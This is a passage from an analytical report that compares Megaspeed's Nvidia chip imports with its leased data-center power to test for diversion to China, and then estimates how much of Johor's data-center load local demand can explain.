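Investigators who have import records can run the Nusajaya calculation in reverse. They work out how much power the imported chips need, add up the powered space that the buyer owns or rents, and compare the two:

Hosting shortfall = number of chips × IT power per chip − IT power at the buyer's sites

Suppose a company has imported 20,000 H100s and rents 15 MW of IT power. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts per H100, the chips need 29 MW, so nearly half of them can't be running at full power at the sites the company has named. They may be in a warehouse or at a site the investigator doesn't know about. The company may have resold them legally, or someone may have diverted them to China. The investigator can't tell which from the 14 MW shortfall alone.

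A company with enough power to run all its imported chips could still have moved them elsewhere and left the racks empty. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward. Sufficient power therefore shows only that the chips could be at the declared location.

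The figures for imported chips and available power have to refer to the same date before one is subtracted from the other. This is difficult because chips arrive in large batches, data halls open months before or after them, and leases end.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that started in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Most of its operations are in Malaysia, where it has a subsidiary called Speedmatrix. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarizes Bloomberg's December 2025 comparison of Megaspeed's imports with the hardware at its sites. According to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. More than half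 were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. C4ADS (2026), a research group, repeats the $4.6 billion figure from press reports.

Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported.

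The gap in Blackwell chips may be even larger. If more than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, at most 68,000 were older models, so the 86,000 in the catalogue must include at least 18,000 Blackwells. Yet Nvidia's teams saw only "a few thousand" Blackwells in the data centers, according to Cryptopolitan. Perhaps the catalogue included chips in some warehouses, or Megaspeed had older chips that the customs records missed. But if the catalogue contained only a few thousand Blackwells, more than 60,000 were unaccounted for, and a surplus of older chips made the overall gap look smaller.

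To convert the imports into power, assume that half the chips were B200s, at 2,090 watts each, and half were H100s or H200s. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists these two older chips together at 700 watts, so the H100's 1,450 watts with overheads can stand for both:

68,000 × 2,090 W + 68,000 × 1,450 W ≈ 240 MW

The chips would need 267 MW if 80% of them were Blackwells, and still 197 MW if none were. These figures assume that every chip runs at maximum power and include Epoch AI's 14% allowance for network and storage equipment. Without that allowance, the 240 MW figure would be about 211 MW.

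### What Megaspeed ordered

Reuters later saw internal Megaspeed records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries, including Speedmatrix's purchases from Aivres, a Californian server supplier. The table shows total orders by chip type.

| Ordered | Systems | Chips | IT power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 3,450 | 27,600 | 40 MW |
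| H200 servers | 3,066 | 24,528 | 36 MW |
| GB300 modules | 249 | 17,928 | 35–40 MW |
| Total | 6,765 | 70,056 | 111–115 MW |

The chip counts depend on how many chips each system holds, which can be checked against the prices. The H100 and H200 servers cost about $244,000 each. Epoch AI values an H100 at $25,000, so eight would account for $200,000, leaving a plausible $44,000 or so for the rest of the server. The GB300 "modules" cost $3.2 million each, which is far too much for a single server but fits a full rack, which State of AI Report's *Compute Index* counts as 72 chips. The power range for the GB300s uses Epoch AI's two figures for the B300, the chip they contain.

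Reuters could not establish which of these orders were fulfilled. The records also include amendments and overlapping deals, so some servers may appear twice.

The GB300 order is particularly doubtful because it dates from July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-ship list. But Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through other companies, and a server maker might already have had some in stock. Cryptopolitan reports that another batch of Blackwells reached Megaspeed in November 2025, so the listing evidently did not stop every delivery.

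The orders also cover only about half as many chips as Megaspeed imported. Most of the difference is in Blackwells, since the 249 racks would contain about 18,000 and the company had imported at least 68,000. A calculation based on the orders alone would therefore miss most of the chips whose location is in doubt.

### Which leases were live, and when

It is harder to find out how much powered space Megaspeed had. Its business addresses provide little evidence. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that business listings led to a near-empty office in Singapore, a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur, and a Malaysian data center and shopping mall. Leases are better evidence, and journalists have found the sizes of four existing or proposed leases in Malaysia.

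| Landlord | Power | Evidence about dates |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | 68.4 MW | Housed Megaspeed's servers in fall 2025; reassigned by February 2026 |
| DayOne | 18 MW | Start unknown; DayOne began ending the contracts in late November 2026 |
| YTL | 96 MW | Entry dated May 2025 for a seven-year agreement; start unknown |
| Computility Technology | 100 MW | Entry dated August 2025 for a proposed deal; two phases due during 2026 |

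Of the four sites, Bridge's has the firmest evidence. Nvidia saw large numbers of servers there in fall 2025, when the site was by far Megaspeed's largest, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer*. In February 2026, Bridge told its lenders that the cloud company Zenlayer had replaced Megaspeed for all 68.4 MW. That power had been "earmarked" for Megaspeed, which may not have used all of it. It is also unclear what happened to the servers.

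*DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes DayOne's 18 MW figure to unnamed people familiar with the company's dealings with lenders. DayOne told banks that it would formally end its relationship with the Megaspeed unit within 90 days.

The YTL lease has the greatest effect on the result. According to a caption in The Business Times, The New York Times found Speedmatrix operating Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor, so at least some of the space was probably in use at some point. YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia chips and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026)). YTL's whole campus in Kulai had only 150 MW operating in mid-2026. If the lease is for that campus, the full 96 MW would have been nearly two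 thirds of that capacity, so Megaspeed may have received its space in stages.

Reuters also lists agreements with Bridge, GDS and Brightray Science, worth $122 million, $66 million and $53 million, without giving their size in megawatts. The YTL lease costs about $1.3 million per megawatt per year. At that price, the GDS agreement would pay for 18 MW for almost three years. The GDS agreement may well be the DayOne lease, since DayOne was GDS's overseas business until early 2025. The Brightray agreement would pay for around 13 MW if it ran for three years. Adding the Bridge agreement to the 68.4 MW would probably count some capacity twice.

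### The result at different dates

The next table compares the power in these leases with the power the chips would need, about 113 MW for the orders and 240 MW for the imports. The leased megawatts are treated as IT power, as is usual in colocation, and the DayOne lease is assumed to have been running already in fall 2025.

| Date and space counted | Power available | Chips ordered | Chips imported |
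|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025: Bridge and DayOne | 86 MW | 27 MW short | 154 MW short |
| Fall 2025: the same plus all of YTL | 182 MW | 69 MW spare | 58 MW short |
| Mid-2026: DayOne and all of YTL | 114 MW | 1 MW spare | 126 MW short |
| Late 2026: the same plus all of Computility | 214 MW | 101 MW spare | 26 MW short |

Megaspeed could not have had the space from all four leases at once, because Bridge had given its share to Zenlayer before either phase of the Computility site was likely to open. Megaspeed therefore never had the leases' combined 282 MW, which would have been more than enough for every imported chip.

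The orders are not much evidence of a problem. If the GB300s never arrived, the remaining servers needed 76 MW, which would have fitted in the Bridge and DayOne space. The imports, however, exceed the known space in every row. Some unlisted halls in Malaysia, together with Megaspeed's Indonesian projects, could plausibly account for the smaller fall 2025 gap of 58 MW. The larger gap of 154 MW would be much harder to explain that way, since it is more than twice the size of the Bridge site.

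The 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued would have needed 125 MW at full power even if all of them were H100s or H200s, but Bridge and DayOne together had only 86 MW. Nvidia must therefore have counted chips at other powered sites, or many of the chips were not running.

Malaysia's electricity figures provide a rough check. At a PUE of 1.4, 240 MW of IT power means about 336 MW at the meter. The data centers on TNB's network together drew 850 MW in December 2025, so Megaspeed's chips would have accounted for about 40% of that if they had all been running in Malaysia at full power. That seems too high for one neocloud, though some of the chips went to Indonesia and servers seldom run at their maximum.

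The same figures suggest that much of the hardware was idle at first. Most of the Blackwells had arrived by about June 2025. Assuming that means 50,000 chips, they would have drawn up to 146 MW if Megaspeed had switched them all on in Malaysia. The combined load of all data centers on TNB's network grew by only 118 MW between March and June. This fits with chips waiting in stock for space, but also with chips that had left the country.

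The results for 2026 are less informative about diversion because Megaspeed was losing data-center space. Zenlayer may have taken over some of Megaspeed's servers at Bridge along with the space, in which case those servers should no longer count as Megaspeed's. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, Malaysia advised operators not to host it (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026)). If operators comply, every chip that Megaspeed still owns in Malaysia will soon count toward a shortfall, even if none has moved.

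### Nvidia's explanation: boxes and warehouses

Nvidia mainly explained the gap by saying that chips were in storage. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips matched the number missing from the data centers. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia stated that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said that it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. If "substantially" meant 95% of the 136,000 chips, for example, 6,800 would still have been unaccounted for.

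Storage is a reasonable explanation for part of 2025. Cryptopolitan reports that Megaspeed completed most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, when the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirements for Southeast Asia were due to start. A company rushing to import chips before a deadline would naturally end up with more than it could install. The entry for the 96 MW YTL lease in Megaspeed's records is also from that month. The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's catalogue would need about 98 MW if 80% of them were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes, so the new lease was about the right size for them.

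The explanation becomes less convincing the longer the chips stay in boxes. Epoch AI values the 50,000 chips at about $1.7 billion, and a neocloud earns nothing from chips it can't rent out, which lose value as newer models are released. Most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months when Bloomberg published its report. The delay doesn't prove diversion, because landlords do deliver halls late, but a count of the boxes with their serial numbers would have been much stronger evidence than a general assurance.

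Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found no evidence of the alleged diversion, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Some equipment was still boxed and awaiting installation. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. Senator Mike Rounds dated the halt to June 2025, a month after Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.

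Huang didn't know when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about the halt but promised to find out, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). He also told the committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). But he wrote in his testimony, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China."

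His account weakens the warehouse explanation but does not refute it. Nvidia could not confirm the contents of boxes it was not allowed to open, so in June 2025 it had only Megaspeed's word for that part of the stock. Nvidia's teams may have opened the same boxes on later visits, which would explain the more confident statements that November and December. Nvidia has not published an inventory that would show whether they did.

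Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and told Bloomberg that it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls. In a November 12, 2026 statement, it said it had cooperated with BIS inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The census could answer the question if the firm checks serial numbers against the suppliers' invoices and publishes the result. The statement doesn't include the number of chips or a list of sites.

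Some chips apparently did reach China by way of Malaysia. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that the server maker Gigabyte said a GB300 rack in Shanghai was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, and that nobody has confirmed how the rack got to China. A rack like this needs only about 0.15 MW, so a power comparison with an uncertainty of tens of megawatts could not have shown that it was missing. Finding one rack in Shanghai is also little evidence about the other 50,000 chips.

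### The American warning sign

Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed a mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centers. BIS had already included a version of this check in its advice to exporters, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025). The tenth of the guidance's eleven new warning signs of diversion is a data center that "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the infrastructure to run the chips it is receiving, such as power, cooling and floor space.

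BIS advises suppliers to get a written statement from the data center confirming that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the type of server in question. It also recommends that the supplier or independent auditors visit the site to check these statements. A warning sign does not by itself make a sale illegal, but exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid finding out that they need a license.

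A supplier that followed this advice could still miss a shortfall spread over several orders. Megaspeed's four H100 and H200 orders needed about 27, 26, 13 and 10 MW. Each would have fitted within the 68.4 MW at Bridge, but the total of 76 MW would not. Bridge could truthfully have confirmed that it had enough power for any one order, and separate suppliers would not have known about each other's orders. BIS could add up the orders if it collected all the statements, but the guidance only tells companies to obtain them. By two days after the guidance was issued, Megaspeed had also completed most of its purchases.

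The BIS guidance also says that data centers able to run 10 MW or more of servers with advanced chips deserve additional scrutiny, because they could give companies from China and other countries of concern access to large amounts of computing for training AI models. Large sites with ample power can therefore attract attention, as can small sites with too little power for their chips.

### The Supermicro case

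US prosecutors have made a stronger claim about a different company, a Southeast Asian server buyer that their indictment calls "Company-1". In 2026 they charged several people connected with the American server maker Supermicro over an alleged scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. Company-1 allegedly ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to the indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, Company-1 lacked the capacity "to store or use" the quantities it was buying, and brokers diverted most of the servers it ordered for the defendants to China.

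Company-1 is not Megaspeed. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies it as a Bangkok-based company, and Epoch AI also concludes the two are probably different.

Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have paid for about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At the wattages above, these chips would need about 140 MW, more than twice the capacity that Bridge had set aside for Megaspeed. The quoted passage does not give Company-1's actual capacity, so outsiders can't calculate the shortfall.

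The words "to store" would rule out the explanation Nvidia gave for Megaspeed. A buyer with too little power might put its servers in a warehouse, but a buyer that also has too little storage space must have sent them somewhere else. Prosecutors can demand leases, warehouse contracts and electricity bills to establish that a buyer lacked both, whereas journalists have to rely on leaks.

Besides its statement about capacity, the indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. These are still allegations, and that sum is only about a fifth of the $2.5 billion total. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the total was diverted, partly because of the statement about capacity. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero because the evidence there comes from journalists' reports instead of an indictment.

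### Malaysia's plan to use the test

Malaysia plans to make this comparison routine with a law requiring data-center operators to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. Tom's Hardware doubts that this will be enough, because the power chips draw varies and the plan lacks physical audits.

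Metered power seems to be weak evidence of whether imported chips are still on site, because load varies with use and an operator can raise it with other equipment. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s, they would draw about 20 MW at full power and a PUE of 1.4. If the meter shows 12 MW, 40% of the chips may be missing, or all of them may be there with too little work to do. If the operator had sent a tenth of its chips to China, the drop in power would be hard to distinguish from this normal variation. If it had sent most of them, it could run older servers or a cryptocurrency mine to keep the load up.

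The law would still give investigators more than they had for Megaspeed, because it would record chip counts and measured load together for the same site and date. Those records could reveal a hall that is supposed to contain 10,000 working chips but draws almost no power for months. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for power they reserve but don't use. That should discourage them from holding large unused reservations, which can make a company appear to have room for chips it has already moved elsewhere.

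## How much of Johor's capacity local demand can explain

Comparing chips with power can expose a company that has too little room for the chips it bought. For Johor as a whole, analysts ask the opposite question: do the state's data centers run more AI computing than customers nearby could plausibly use? They call the remainder excess capacity:

Excess capacity = measured load × AI share − local AI demand − identified foreign tenants

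With current figures, the answer for Johor can be anything from zero to nearly a gigawatt. The largest uncertainty is what counts as "local".

### Malaysia, Singapore and the wider region

The narrowest definition of local demand covers only users in Malaysia, a country of about 34 million people with a GDP of roughly $450 billion. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) suggests that these users needed little data-center capacity before the boom. In 2024 the Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur where many of the country's banks and large companies have their offices, had 37 data centers with a combined capacity of 107 MW, and most were smaller than 10 MW. Johor had almost no capacity in 2020 but about 80% of the national total in 2024, and AMRO attributes its large sites to demand from international operators.

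A wider definition of local demand includes Singapore's. Data centers were using 7% of Singapore's electricity when its government imposed a moratorium on new ones in 2019. Investors then turned to Malaysia, according to *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom* (Chandler, 2025). Singapore lifted the moratorium in January 2022, but new projects have to meet sustainability requirements. AMRO thinks some operators that rent space to many small customers can afford to meet them, but hyperscalers are less able to, so large projects still have a reason to go to Johor. AsiaOne puts Johor's gain from the moratorium at US$35 billion.

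The size of this overflow depends on what Singapore would have built without the moratorium. An analyst at the research firm datacenterHawk told Nikkei Asia that Johor had reached more than 900 MW in three years, while Singapore had taken 12 to 14 years to build as much. Singapore's pace was therefore about 70 MW a year. If it had continued at that pace from 2019 to 2026, it would have added roughly 500 MW, much of it for ordinary computing. The AI boom would presumably have raised the pace, so 500 MW may be too low.

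The widest definition of local demand covers all of Southeast Asia, which has nearly 700 million people and a GDP of about $4 trillion. Many companies already served the region from Singapore, so some of the overflow from Singapore was regional demand. An analyst who adds estimates of the overflow and of Southeast Asian demand will count some of the same servers twice.

### Four ways to estimate demand

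The quickest way to estimate local demand is to compare Malaysia with another country, but the result depends heavily on which ratio is used. *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns* (Amin, 2026) reports that a Malaysian legislator put data centers' share of American electricity use at about 4.4%. The United States uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, so its data centers draw about 20 GW on average. The table applies three American ratios to Malaysia.

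| Yardstick | United States | Implied load in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 60 watts per person | 2,000 MW |
| Share of electricity | 4.4% | 700 MW |
| GDP | 0.7 GW per $1 trillion | 320 MW |

Malaysia's data centers were drawing 1,374 MW in August 2026, according to The Star's *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (2026). That is less than they would draw at the American level of data-center power per person, but about four times what they would draw at the American level per dollar of GDP. GDP is probably the better guide to local demand, because companies and consumers have to pay for computing. Even the GDP comparison overstates local demand, because American data centers also serve customers all over the world.

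These ratios cover every kind of data center. For AI alone, one can assign each country a share of the world's AI chips in proportion to its GDP. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world total at 15 million H100e. The next table assumes 1,000 H100e per megawatt of IT power and a PUE of 1.4.

| Users | Share of world GDP | H100e | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 0.4% | 60,000 | 85 MW |
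| Malaysia and Singapore | 0.9% | 135,000 | 190 MW |
| All of Southeast Asia | 3.6% | 540,000 | 760 MW |

These figures are too low in that the world total has grown since then. But AI companies use many of their chips to develop models instead of serving customers, and poorer countries probably spend a smaller share of their income on AI, so the figures also overstate local demand. The 85 MW for Malaysia looks high compared with the 107 MW that the whole Klang Valley had for all computing in 2024.

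Local demand can also be estimated from cloud spending. At Epoch AI's standard prices, a megawatt of IT power costs $38 million including servers. An owner that has to replace the servers after five years, pay for electricity and earn a profit would need to charge about $10 million a year for it, so $1 billion of annual spending on AI computing would pay for about 100 MW. The spending figure is hard to get because companies often buy AI, storage and office software on the same bill, and a Malaysian company's contract may be with a cloud provider's Singapore subsidiary for servers in a third country.

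Network traffic is a poor measure of AI use because the amount of data has little to do with the amount of computing. An hour of high-definition video takes up a few gigabytes but needs hardly any processing once encoded. A chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes of text but may take several expensive chips to produce. In a training run, thousands of chips can compute for weeks on data copied to the site once, and nearly all the traffic between them stays inside the building.

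The fourth method is to add up the tenants whose leases are public. It is the most reliable method for a given building, but it leaves out neocloud customers and tenants whose leases are private.

All four methods are poorly suited to AI training because they link demand to where people live, spend money or sign leases. Chandler explains that games, stock trading and video need servers near their users because every millisecond of delay matters. No user is waiting during training, so a company can do it wherever power and land are cheap, even thousands of miles from the people who will use the model. The same is increasingly true of AI agents, because a user who gives an agent an hour of programming work will not notice a delay of a fifth of a second. Johor's data centers can therefore serve users anywhere, and a server in Oregon can answer questions from Kuala Lumpur. An estimate of local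 AI demand is thus an upper limit on how much of Johor's load serves local users.

### The inputs for Johor

The national load has to be divided between Johor and the rest of Malaysia first, and the available sources imply very different shares.

| Basis for Johor's share | Share | Johor's load in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum demand in peninsular Malaysia (Wood Mackenzie) | 51% | 700 MW |
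| Johor's electricity use in late 2025 (Wood Mackenzie) | 73% | 1,010 MW |
| Operating capacity in 2024 (AMRO) | 80% | 1,100 MW |
| Share of the peninsula's electricity in 2026 (BMI) | 86% | 1,180 MW |
| Capacity of medium and large sites in December 2024 (The Star) | 95% | 1,310 MW |

The estimate in the second row is the closest to a measurement. Wood Mackenzie's *Johor's data centres could consume 40% electricity demand by 2035* puts the state's electricity demand at 2.6 GW and the data centers' share of consumption at about 24%. Multiplying the two gives about 620 MW, or 73% of the 850 MW that data centers on TNB's network drew in December 2025. If the 2.6 GW is peak rather than average demand, Johor's data centers draw less than 620 MW on average.

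The research firm BMI has a higher estimate, which puts Johor's data centers at 6% of the peninsula's electricity supply in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). All of Malaysia's data centers averaged 7%, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). Johor would then account for roughly 86% of the country's data-center electricity, leaving very little for the Klang Valley. The 86% is rough because both percentages are rounded.

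The top and bottom rows show capacity, including space not yet in use. The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025) lists 2,248 MW at 11 projects in Johor and 108 MW at eight sites in the Klang Valley, but together the 19 were drawing only 434.5 MW. The calculation below uses 700, 1,000 and 1,300 MW.

No official source gives the share of this power that goes to AI, although Malaysia's restriction on new data centers unrelated to AI has probably raised it. The national load grew by about 940 MW between December 2024 and August 2026. If all that growth was for AI and none of the earlier load was, the share would be 68%. But some older sites must also have been filling up with ordinary servers then. Epoch AI estimates the share at 44% for Amazon's campuses in New Albany, Ohio, one example of a large cloud company's mix of AI and other computing. A range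 of 40% to 80%, with a central estimate of 60%, seems reasonable.

That middle value would leave 400 MW of ordinary computing in Johor. Overflow from Singapore alone could account for that much, assuming Singapore's old pace of building.

Journalists have identified both a foreign tenant and a size for very few leases. The cloud company Zenlayer leases 68.4 MW at Bridge, equivalent to about 100 MW at the meter. Adding Megaspeed's leases with DayOne and YTL would bring the total to about 250 MW, if all three sites are in Johor and were in full use in August. An analyst could also reasonably subtract none of this, because Zenlayer and Megaspeed sell computing to other companies, so knowing the tenant doesn't identify the users.

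### The result

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor's measured load | 700 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,300 MW |
| AI share | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Load from AI | 280 MW | 600 MW | 1,040 MW |
| Local AI demand | 760 MW | 190 MW | 85 MW |
| Identified foreign tenants | 250 MW | 100 MW | 0 MW |
| Excess capacity | −730 MW (none) | 310 MW | 955 MW |

The middle column counts Malaysia and Singapore as local. Its 310 MW corresponds to about 220 MW of IT power, or 220,000 H100e. The high column counts only Malaysia as local. The low column counts all of Southeast Asia and is negative, which means the region could use far more AI computing than Johor provides.

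The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Lowest result | Highest result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local AI demand, 760 or 85 MW | −260 MW | 415 MW | 675 MW |
| AI share, 40% or 80% | 110 MW | 510 MW | 400 MW |
| Johor's load, 700 or 1,300 MW | 130 MW | 490 MW | 360 MW |
| Foreign tenants, 250 or 0 MW | 160 MW | 410 MW | 250 MW |

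The result depends most on the estimate of local demand, which varies mainly with whom the analyst counts as a local user. Even if TNB published exact figures for Johor's load, analysts would still disagree about whether a shopper in Jakarta is a local user. Johor surely doesn't serve the entire region, since Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have data centers of their own. In the middle case, the excess disappears if Johor meets about two thirds of Southeast Asia's estimated AI demand, a share that seems high but not absurd for the region's largest hub.

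The 310 MW also includes power used by companies whose presence in Johor is public. Nikkei Asia lists Microsoft and Oracle among them but doesn't say how much power they use, so the formula can't subtract it. "Excess" here means only power that nobody has matched to a customer.

Starting from capacity instead of measured load would make the excess more than six times as large. Wood Mackenzie puts the maximum demand of Johor's data centers at 3.8 GW, which would give an excess of 1,990 MW with the other middle assumptions unchanged. Most of that excess would be power that nobody was using.

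### The argument that domestic demand is too small

In the South China Morning Post article that The Star republished, Joe Gao argued that Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand still had limited demand for such large investments in high-end computing, "making Chinese enterprises a crucial customer base" for the region's data centers. Gao is a board member of an investment firm that specializes in Chinese AI businesses expanding into Southeast Asia.

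Others in the industry agree with the first half of this. Peter Wu, who runs the Taiwanese supercomputer builder Taiwan AI Cloud, told Nikkei Asia that Malaysia has cheap electricity and plenty of land but little domestic demand for AI chips. He had seen few AI projects by Malaysia's government or companies, and said Asia has fewer rich customers and rich startups than the United States. The datacenterHawk analyst, Dedi Iskandar, said some of the building in Johor was going ahead without strong local demand, so people feared an oversupply.

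Gao is very probably right that Malaysian demand alone can't fill Johor's AI halls. In the middle case, Johor's AI load of 600 MW means about 430 MW of IT power, which would cost customers around $4.3 billion a year. That is nearly 1% of Malaysia's GDP, an implausible amount for Malaysians to spend on computing in a single state. The same sum is about 0.4% of the combined GDP of Malaysia and Singapore and 0.1% of Southeast Asia's.

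Gao's inference from weak domestic demand to Chinese customers needs more evidence. A hall that Malaysians don't fill could have American, Japanese or Singaporean customers. His list of countries also leaves out Singapore, Johor's most obvious foreign market, and Indonesia, the region's largest economy. He may well know from his work who rents the space, since his firm deals with these companies. In that case, his knowledge of the customers is the evidence, and the size of Malaysia's market adds little. His business also gives him a reason to stress how much the region needs Chinese clients.

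Robert Cheng, an analyst at BofA Global Research, told Nikkei Asia that AI computing was still in short supply. He was talking about demand in general, while Wu and Gao were talking about particular countries, so the claims don't conflict. If computing is scarce worldwide, Johor's operators can fill their data halls without many local customers or dependence on Chinese ones.

### American cloud companies and regional platforms

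American cloud companies are probably the strongest alternative explanation. Google plans to spend US$15 billion on data centers and cloud operations in Malaysia over two years, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). At Epoch AI's prices, that would pay for about 390 MW of IT power, including servers, or 470 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. One American company could therefore add more than the middle-case excess. However, the plan covers all of Malaysia, and future spending can't explain electricity that Johor used in August.

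There are also signs of American demand within Johor. Focus Malaysia attributes YTL Power's decision to double the planned capacity of its Kulai campus to "robust demand from Western operators", but Gao calls Chinese companies the primary clients of Malaysian data centers. The two statements are about a year apart, and the mix of customers may have changed as American companies expanded and the rules on Chinese ones tightened. Neither source gives a breakdown in megawatts. Cloud companies also rent servers to customers from many countries, so a lease held by an American company doesn't show who uses the servers.

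Regional shopping and video platforms can explain another part of the load. Southeast Asia's online retail market is growing quickly, and three of its well-known platforms, Lazada, TikTok Shop and Temu, belong to Chinese companies. Servers leased by a Chinese company in Johor can therefore be meeting Southeast Asian demand, for example by streaming videos to Indonesian users. An analyst who subtracts both the region's demand and the platform's lease removes the same servers twice and underestimates the excess.

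These platforms use AI to recommend products and videos, so some of their servers belong in the AI share. The platforms seem a less convincing explanation for the newest halls. Alex Liew, who chairs the Malaysian technology association PIKOM, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies were now mainly looking for data centers to train AI models and store the data those models produce. He was giving his impression of investors' plans in 2025 rather than a count of servers.

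### Building early and empty halls

Much of Johor's capacity has no users yet, so hidden customers aren't needed to explain it. Choy (2025) reports in *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* that Malaysia's Energy Commission had reviewed data centers' power use and customer commitments and found that some applications were probably speculative. The government had therefore lowered its forecasts, worried that other electricity customers might have to pay for power stations and lines that data centers never used.

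| Date | Load | Demand declared or contracted by operators | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 603 MW | 1,276 MW | 47% |
| April 2026 | 1,102 MW | 2,050 MW | 54% |
| August 2026 | 1,374 MW | 2,346 MW | 58.5% |

The April figures come from Choy (2026), *Malaysia’s data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity*. These ratios are more than twice the 17% to 23% found by dividing the load by all the power reserved for completed projects. The ministers' smaller totals probably include only the power operators have said they need at their current stage. By this measure, the data centers are gradually filling up, though the government wants them to reach 85%.

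Companies also keep planning far more capacity than they now use. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) reports that the region's planned data-center capacity is four times its operating capacity. The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) reports that projects in Malaysia had approval for 12.3 GW of electricity supply by August 2026, but that the government expects their maximum demand to reach only 8.39 GW in 2030. About a third of the approved supply would then be unused.

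The 310 MW in the middle case is calculated from electricity that data centers actually used, so empty halls and early construction can't explain it, though they are good explanations for why Johor's announced capacity is so large relative to its population. The 310 MW must reflect use by customers or errors in the other assumptions.

### Why Dublin and Northern Virginia would fail the same test

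Many places host more computing than their residents use. Northern Virginia became a hub because early internet networks met there, and cheap power and tax breaks continued to attract companies. Dublin attracted American companies that wanted to serve Europe from an English-speaking country with low corporate taxes. The table uses average loads for all kinds of computing, from 2023 for the United States and Virginia, 2024 for Ireland and 2026 for Malaysia and Johor.

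| Place | Data-center load | Watts per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 1,374 MW | 40 |
| United States | 20,000 MW | 60 |
| Ireland | 800 MW | 150 |
| Johor (middle estimate) | 1,000 MW | 240 |
| Virginia | 3,900 MW | 440 |

If people everywhere needed as much data-center power as the average American, 60% of Ireland's load would be excess, along with 75% of Johor's and 86% of Virginia's. Yet nobody concludes from this that Virginia is hiding foreign computing. The result also depends on the area chosen, since Malaysia as a whole, including Johor, has less load per person than the American average.

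Governments often want data-center capacity that exceeds local demand. AMRO counts cloud computing, hosting and data processing for foreign customers as service exports, and Malaysia offers data-center companies tax incentives to invest. Its semiconductor factories also package far more chips than Malaysians buy. Any successful export industry has more capacity than local demand can explain, so excess capacity alone is hardly evidence of Chinese users in particular.

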